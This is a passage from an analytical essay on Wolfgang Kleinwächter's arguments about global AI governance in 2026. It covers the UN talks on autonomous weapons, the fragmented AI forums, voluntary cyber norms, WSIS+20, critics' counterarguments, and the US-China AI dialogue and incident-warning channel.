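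Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, recalls that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them in 2023 to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. The talks entered their last year with what diplomats call a two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, for example because the weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Armies could keep the rest if they limited where and against what they used them. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that the chairman was calling for urgent progress, while the United States and Russia thought existing law was enough.

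Kleinwächter demands a human in the loop, who approves the attack on each target. This is stricter than a two-tier agreement, which could let a commander release a weapon that then finds its own targets within set limits. The draft under discussion in 2025 required "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), and delegations were still disputing what that phrase meant.

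The final session of the expert talks ended in Geneva early on 5 September 2026. The governments adopted a report affirming that armies need human control and judgment to comply with international law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down", though still a sufficient basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for such a treaty, reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on the cuts. The final text covers only humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, while earlier drafts covered all international law. It also omits earlier references to ethics and to the design and predictability of weapons.

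Those cuts removed much of Kleinwächter's own reasoning. He objects to machines killing people because it goes against human rights and humanity, however accurate the machine is. Under the September text, human control is a means of obeying the laws of war, so an army could argue that a machine needs little supervision if it obeys those laws better than the army's soldiers do.

In November the convention's members had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed it. By September 76 states were in favour, compared with 42 that had joined a statement supporting negotiations a year earlier. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*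 (2026).

The majority could leave the convention and write its own treaty, as states did on landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States, whose arms race the Potsdam signatories most want to stop. Both also opposed the December 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems. Their opposition suggests how reluctant they are to accept human control as a principle in a UN text, though it doesn't prove that either wants a machine to launch missiles.

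### Seven forums and one small remedy

Kleinwächter also worries that the discussion forums for AI are dividing. In mid-2026 he counted seven:

1. the Global Partnership on AI, which belongs to the OECD;
2. the Hiroshima process of the G7, with a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers;
3. the yearly AI summits that began at Bletchley Park;
4. the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue;
5. initiatives from India, the Arab countries and the African Union;
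6. China's WAICO, with which he groups Russia's plans;
7. *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that Pope Leo XIV published in May 2026.

His count of seven is loose, since one entry is an encyclical, which is a letter, and the fifth covers several separate programmes. But he gives good examples of the forums ignoring one another. When the ministers of the Global Partnership met in New Delhi in February 2026, they welcomed the G7 process and the AI summit but did not mention the UN's work or the African and Chinese proposals. The G7 countries have avoided taking a position on the UN process.

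He accepts that more discussions can bring more ideas, but he fears that closed communities will duplicate each other's work, until "the right hand doesn't know anymore what the left hand is doing". His own history gives some reason to worry less. In 2019 the OECD adopted five principles for AI, covering matters such as transparency, safety and accountability. The G20 leaders endorsed them the same year, and by his account they played a key role in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Ideas evidently spread between forums without a formal link, at least among governments that already think alike. The forums that need help are those with little in common politically, which are also the least likely to accept it.

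In July 2026, the UN had its first chance to bring the discussions together. The AI Panel published its first report on 1 July, which runs to about 50 pages and covers subjects from AI research and health to security, human rights and child protection. Its experts say that governments need evidence before they make important decisions, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence exists. The Panel has the same problem, since its second report is not due until April 2027.

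Participants in the Global Dialogue discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN had received more than 1,500 written contributions by the spring. Participants looked for common ground on testing, risks and standards, especially where children are concerned. A key demand was that humans keep the final decision in law enforcement, healthcare, employment and military uses of AI, which extends Kleinwächter's point about weapons to other areas. In his account in DENIC's report for July and August, Kleinwächter mentions no agreement on any of this. Participants also criticised the number of separate forums and called for a "dialogue of dialogues".

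That same month the UN's telecommunications agency announced another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the software executive Marc Benioff chair it, and its members include senior figures from Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. The commission intends to promote a multistakeholder approach, but Kleinwächter noticed that nobody from civil society belongs to it. He also could not tell how it would relate to the AI Panel.

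His own remedy, proposed in his April statement, is for the IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group and the AI Panel to each send one liaison to the other. The Advisory Group plans the IGF's yearly meeting and oversees its work in between. He knows the arrangement from ICANN, whose board has long had non-voting liaisons. The only personal link he can find at present is Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the Panel and formerly co-chaired the IGF's Leadership Panel.

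EuroDIG, the European regional forum on internet governance, took up the proposal in Brussels on 26 May and specified that the liaisons would have no vote. A month later the advisory group met in Nairobi and put the matter off to "a later date". Kleinwächter writes nothing more about it in his summer report. The group did approve a policy network on AI, one of four it chose from more than 60 proposals, according to CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026). The network gives the IGF its own year-round discussion of AI, but without a link to the Panel it could add to the duplication Kleinwächter complains about.

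Exchanging liaisons would require almost no resources and no treaty, which makes the delay look worse. But it would achieve little by itself, because both bodies belong to the UN system. The other forums on his list would remain as separate as before, and the country that most firmly rejects the UN process would have no new reason to join.

### Why he values small agreements

Kleinwächter's history of the UN helps explain why he settles for so little. In 1946 the General Assembly called freedom of information a fundamental human right and decided to hold a conference on it. The conference failed in 1948, as the Cold War began. In the 1970s and 1980s developing countries asked for a "New World Information and Communication Order", but the project ended in a quarrel between supporters of media control and supporters of a free flow of information. WSIS succeeded in 2003 and 2005, when governments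 still hoped that globalisation would benefit everyone. He thinks the climate now is much closer to the one in which the earlier efforts failed, so he would rather protect what governments agreed in better times than ask them for something large.

He applies the same thinking to cybersecurity. In 2015 the UN's members accepted eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. For example, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or let attackers use their territory. In 2024 governments added a directory of contact points, so that officials know whom to call in another country during an incident. The directory has a similar purpose to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, an idea from the Cuban missile crisis that Kleinwächter recalls in his essay on the *Potsdam Call*.

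A permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism for Cybersecurity, met for the first time in July 2026 to work on both. Its chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also helps lead preparations for the Global Dialogue on AI. Governments still disagree on whether to apply the eleven norms or write a binding convention.

The norms are voluntary, so they can't stop a government that is willing to break them. In December 2015, the year the UN adopted them, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The norms do give other governments an agreed standard for condemning such an attack. A directory can help when two governments both want to prevent a misunderstanding, but it too is little use against deliberate aggression.

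WSIS+20 is the small agreement he values most. In the 2026 outlook on CircleID he wrote that it had "lit some candles of hope". According to the Estonian Internet Foundation's *WSIS+20*, a summary of his opinion piece on the result, he regards it as a bridge rather than a breakthrough. The text of 17 December 2025 made the IGF permanent, confirmed the 2005 definition and repeated that human rights apply online as they do offline. It also set up a task force on how to pay for digital development in poorer countries and scheduled the next review for 2035.

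This is a fair defence of an agreement that preserves an institution. The IGF no longer depends on the UN renewing its mandate. The UN's AI bodies lack that security, because the General Assembly will decide how to proceed with the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in autumn 2027.

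## Where others disagree and what the evidence shows

### Is a worldwide framework worth pursuing?

Before governments review the UN's AI bodies in 2027, they might ask whether they need a worldwide framework. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* warns that anyone waiting for one may wait a long time. It uses "fragmentation" to mean a division of laws, and argues that the rules that matter will emerge where people use AI, such as in banks that decide on loans, laboratories that develop diagnostics and city governments that choose what to build.

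This view is reasonable because a bank supervisor already knows what unfair lending looks like and can punish it, while a diplomat in Geneva usually knows neither the loan market nor the software. Countries that try different laws can also learn from each other's mistakes, but under a single global law they would have nothing to compare.

CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, reaches a less sweeping conclusion. It observes that the main powers have much the same goals for AI, including safety, basic rights, innovation and national security, but rank them differently. It then compares these powers by how firmly the state controls AI and how concentrated private power is. In China the state is in charge and companies serve its aims. The United States is moving closer to that model, because the Trump administration wants influence over everything from chips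 to finished products. The EU regulates a few powerful companies, most of them foreign.

CERRE advises the EU to build a "countermodel" with middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore rather than become a third digital empire. This model would combine moderate state control with more competition. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project. Moderate state control would suit both companies, but the tougher competition enforcement that CERRE also wants would not.

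Kleinwächter has not replied to these two publications, but his texts suggest how he might. He does not ask for a single rulebook, so he could accept different lending rules in different countries. He cares about who takes part. An example in his 2026 outlook on CircleID is the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in 2001. When Western states invited the rest of the world to join, most countries of the Global South refused because they had not helped to draft it. The UN then negotiated its own convention, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Countries of the Global South could refuse a European countermodel for AI for the same reason.

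However, the example also supports CERRE's position. The UN negotiators kept the Hanoi text broadly consistent with the Budapest one, so a treaty that a smaller group had written more than twenty years earlier still shaped the worldwide version.

Most governments seem to want a seat in a universal forum. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026), 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva in July, and more than 60 ministers attended. The chairs found "emerging areas of convergence" on subjects such as child protection and help for poorer countries. Because these are themes rather than commitments, the turnout is better evidence that governments want such a forum than that it produces results.

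The case for accepting divided laws is persuasive when the harm stays in one country. It is much weaker for autonomous weapons or an AI system that attacks foreign networks, since no bank supervisor or hospital can do anything about those. The Council on Foreign Relations article is explicitly about AI adoption, so it hardly discusses the military dangers that worry Kleinwächter most.

### Does the internet's history carry over to AI?

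A domain name has to lead to the same place for everyone. If Russia and the United States kept different master lists, the same address could take their users to different computers, and messages between the two countries would go astray. So even governments that distrust each other gain from sharing one list. AI gives them no such reason to cooperate, because two countries can train different models on different data under different laws and both models will work.

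Kleinwächter describes two camps on this question in DENIC's report for April to June 2026. The first, rooted in the internet community, says that AI would not exist without the internet and that principles such as openness, transparency and bottom-up decisions largely apply to AI as well. It would develop these principles further rather than start over. The second camp, mostly from business, computer science and mathematics, answers that the critical resources of AI are data and algorithms, which by their nature elude global coordination. Kleinwächter does not take sides there, but his proposed definition of AI governance puts him in the first camp.

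Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford, makes the sceptical case in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (2026). He sits on the ICANN selection committee that Kleinwächter once chaired. He points out that companies can charge for each unique domain name, and that part of the income goes to ICANN, which uses it to pay for open participation. AI has no equivalent fee. ICANN was also lucky that the US government wanted to give up administering the names and that a group of respected engineers was ready to help. Above all, people then wanted "one world, one Internet", and Mok doubts that any sane person wants "one world, one AI". Most governments would like more models to choose from, preferably some in their own languages.

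Kleinwächter could reply that he never proposed an ICANN for AI. His model is the 2005 definition, which also covers cybersecurity and human rights, areas with no master list to protect. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) support this reply in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They credit WSIS with bringing in civil society and poorer countries, and with avoiding a global treaty and rigid standards, none of which depended on domain names. But they also report persistent criticism that WSIS produced few tangible results. The lessons that carry over most easily are about how to hold a discussion, and they help less with reaching a decision.

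His own division of the internet into two layers makes the problem worse. AI belongs on the upper layer, with services and national laws, where he has called fragmentation "unstoppable". The cooperation he admires concerned names and addresses, which are on the lower layer. If AI follows the internet's history, countries are more likely to end up with divided laws.

Kleinwächter's newest evidence for self-government comes from Africa. In DENIC's report for July and August 2026, he describes how a businessman's lawsuits over blocks of IP addresses threw AFRINIC, the continent's address registry, into crisis and led to the dissolution of its board in 2024. AFRINIC now has a new board and has chosen a new chief executive. He concludes that the internet community can manage a crisis "without external interference". But he also reports that the African Union and the government of Mauritius intervened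 in the proceedings. IP addresses also have to be unique, so even a recovery without outside help would be weak evidence about AI.

Mok draws a narrower, more defensible lesson. Civil society had a place in ICANN from the start, however imperfect, but has almost none in AI governance today. The case for sharing power more widely does not depend on AI resembling the domain name system.

If governments cooperate on AI, their motive will probably be a common danger, since they have no common infrastructure to protect. The nuclear powers agreed on arms limits because they faced a common danger. This motive is weaker than the need to protect shared infrastructure, because a country that ignores an AI risk may benefit for years before anything goes wrong, while leaving the internet's shared list of names causes trouble at once.

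### Do non-binding agreements change what states do?

Kleinwächter himself provides some of the best evidence against the small agreements he favors. In his 2026 outlook, he admits that more than twenty-five years of UN talks on cybersecurity "did not stop the digital arms race". Governments were investing billions in new weapons while their diplomats discussed restraint. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect the new UN mechanism to achieve a breakthrough in digital disarmament.

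In CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026), Joanna Kulesza, a law professor in Łódź, argues that the IGF's permanent status "has not translated into authority". She thinks governments now shape the internet through criminal law, national security policy and alliances, because these are faster and enforceable. A prosecutor can demand data from a company, whereas the IGF can only publish its conclusions. NATO treats undersea cables and cloud systems as part of collective defence, so its members judge suppliers by political loyalty as well as technical quality. Kulesza expects overlapping and sometimes clashing layers of security rules, criminal law and technical practice rather than a splinternet, with the companies that run the infrastructure caught in between.

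Several recent measures support her. China's amended cybersecurity law took effect in January 2026, and operators of critical infrastructure must now report some serious incidents within 60 minutes. Penalties can reach the equivalent of one million euros. In August Trump authorised vetted American companies to attack foreign criminal groups online if the government gives them written permission. Commentators compared this to the letters kings once used to license pirates. The UN's voluntary norms have no deadlines or fines, and they did not prevent Washington from licensing private attacks on computers in other countries.

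Binding law has its own difficulties, however, because a treaty cannot compel a government that stays out of it. Only 72 of the UN's 193 members had signed the Hanoi cybercrime convention by the end of 2025, and it takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it. The United States sent representatives to the signing ceremony but did not sign, and neither did more than half of the EU's member states. Western critics think the convention defines crimes too vaguely and protects human rights too weakly.

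Some modest promises have lasted. Members of the World Trade Organization agreed in the late 1990s not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed this temporary pledge several times. Governments gave up little by keeping it, and they could hardly collect a tariff in secret. Cyber weapons, by contrast, are valuable and easy to hide.

The G7 countries' voluntary code for AI developers lies somewhere in between. It includes a request that companies report how they manage risks. Since taking part is voluntary, one would expect the companies with the most to hide to stay away. Kleinwächter says the yearly reports have proved useful, but he also cites a January 2026 Brookings analysis, according to which some important developers do not feel obliged to take part.

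Kleinwächter defends the small steps in the same outlook. He calls the directory of government contacts "a small but good confidence-building measure" and hopes that governments will not use force against each other while they are talking. That hope goes too far, because Russia was taking part in the UN's cyber talks when it invaded Ukraine. The directory is easier to defend because it is more modest and requires almost no resources.

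Kulesza is closer to Kleinwächter than her argument first suggests. She thinks the UN norms give states concrete guidance even though they aren't binding, and that engineers and civil society can still influence how governments apply new laws. Their main difference is that Kleinwächter wants to protect the open forums, while Kulesza would send more of their participants to work with prosecutors and security officials. Given what governments have done since 2025, her advice seems more useful for anyone who wants to change a particular rule.

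### The powers in autumn 2026

By early September, Kleinwächter had described the American government as rejecting worldwide rules and the Chinese government as supporting them while trying to lead. He expected both to rely on their own strength. Kleinwächter (2026) returned to the subject in two DENIC reports on 21 October and another on 17 November. His topics included the UN Security Council's discussion of AI and Trump's "Super Intelligence Force".

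American policy that autumn largely fitted Kleinwächter's account. On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force" and dismissed calls to slow AI down as a politically motivated hoax. The new body is presumably the "Super Intelligence Force" of Kleinwächter's November report, and the White House did not say whether it would be military or civilian. Later that month Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. By 19 November he had moved a little, agreeing with Xi in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he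 again opposed global regulation in a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders the same day.

James Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, offers an explanation for the apparent contradiction in *US AI Policy Applies Two Scales at Home and Abroad* (CircleID, 2026). In June the administration cited national security in ordering the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from two of its most advanced models. Görgen argues that Washington calls the risk a hoax when it might restrain American industry, and a real threat when it helps decide which foreigners get the technology. If he is right, "my country first" is compatible with taking the dangers seriously. A simpler explanation is that some officials have become more worried as the models have improved. Both explanations may be true.

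The clearest confirmation of Kleinwächter's view came from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency whose members met in Doha from 9 November. Anthony Rutkowski's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* (CircleID, 2026) describes the American proposal. The ITU had adopted a resolution on AI in 2022, partly at the suggestion of the United States and Canada. The United States now wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, delete references to shared concerns, and forbid ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Australia and the African, European and Arab groups proposed only modest changes, as did China, India and Vietnam in a joint text. India belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, so its choice of partners shows how loose the supposed blocs are.

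Before the conference, Kleinwächter had also warned that Russia had announced it would again raise the issue of state oversight of the internet's critical resources, its names and addresses. If other governments support that idea, they will threaten the lower layer, which he had thought safe because everyone needs it.

His account fits the direct talks between Washington and Beijing less well. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recalls that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an official AI dialogue, the first between their governments since May 2024. They formally established it during Xi's state visit to Washington in September, along with a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Security Council also had AI on its agenda that month, but the two leaders took the practical step.

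The US and Chinese governments did not agree on a name for their AI dialogue. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had accepted the American term. This disagreement seems to go further than the problem Kleinwächter complains about, which is that governments mean different things by the same words.

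The plans became more specific in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel also has no public deadline, although China's own operators have a 60-minute deadline in some cases.

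Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This comes close to Kleinwächter's firmest demand, even though both governments had voted against a UN text on human control of nuclear command systems less than a year before. But "involved" is a weaker word than he would choose, because an officer who approves a list of targets in the morning is involved in every strike that day, even if a machine carries out the strikes alone.

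The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect this to strain relations.

China may also have a stronger motive to cooperate than Kleinwächter suggests. He mostly describes China as using AI diplomacy to gain influence and markets. But in DENIC's report for July and August, he also quotes Xi asking at the World AI Conference how to ensure security "when algorithms are part of decision-making". In Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes, Xi urged both countries to deal with AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. These speeches suit Beijing's diplomacy and don't establish what its policy is. Still, if Beijing is sincerely worried about losing control of AI, it has reasons to want safety talks even if they win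 it no allies.

Kleinwächter was right that the rivalry between the United States and China obstructs worldwide rules. The two governments still reached an arrangement with each other, and the rivalry may have given them a reason to, since each has most to fear from the other's AI systems. The arrangement resembles the small confidence-building steps he recommends, but they made it outside the UN, and neither has announced a role in it for civil society. Other governments, such as Kenya's or Germany's, will learn of an alert only if the United States or China chooses to pass it on.
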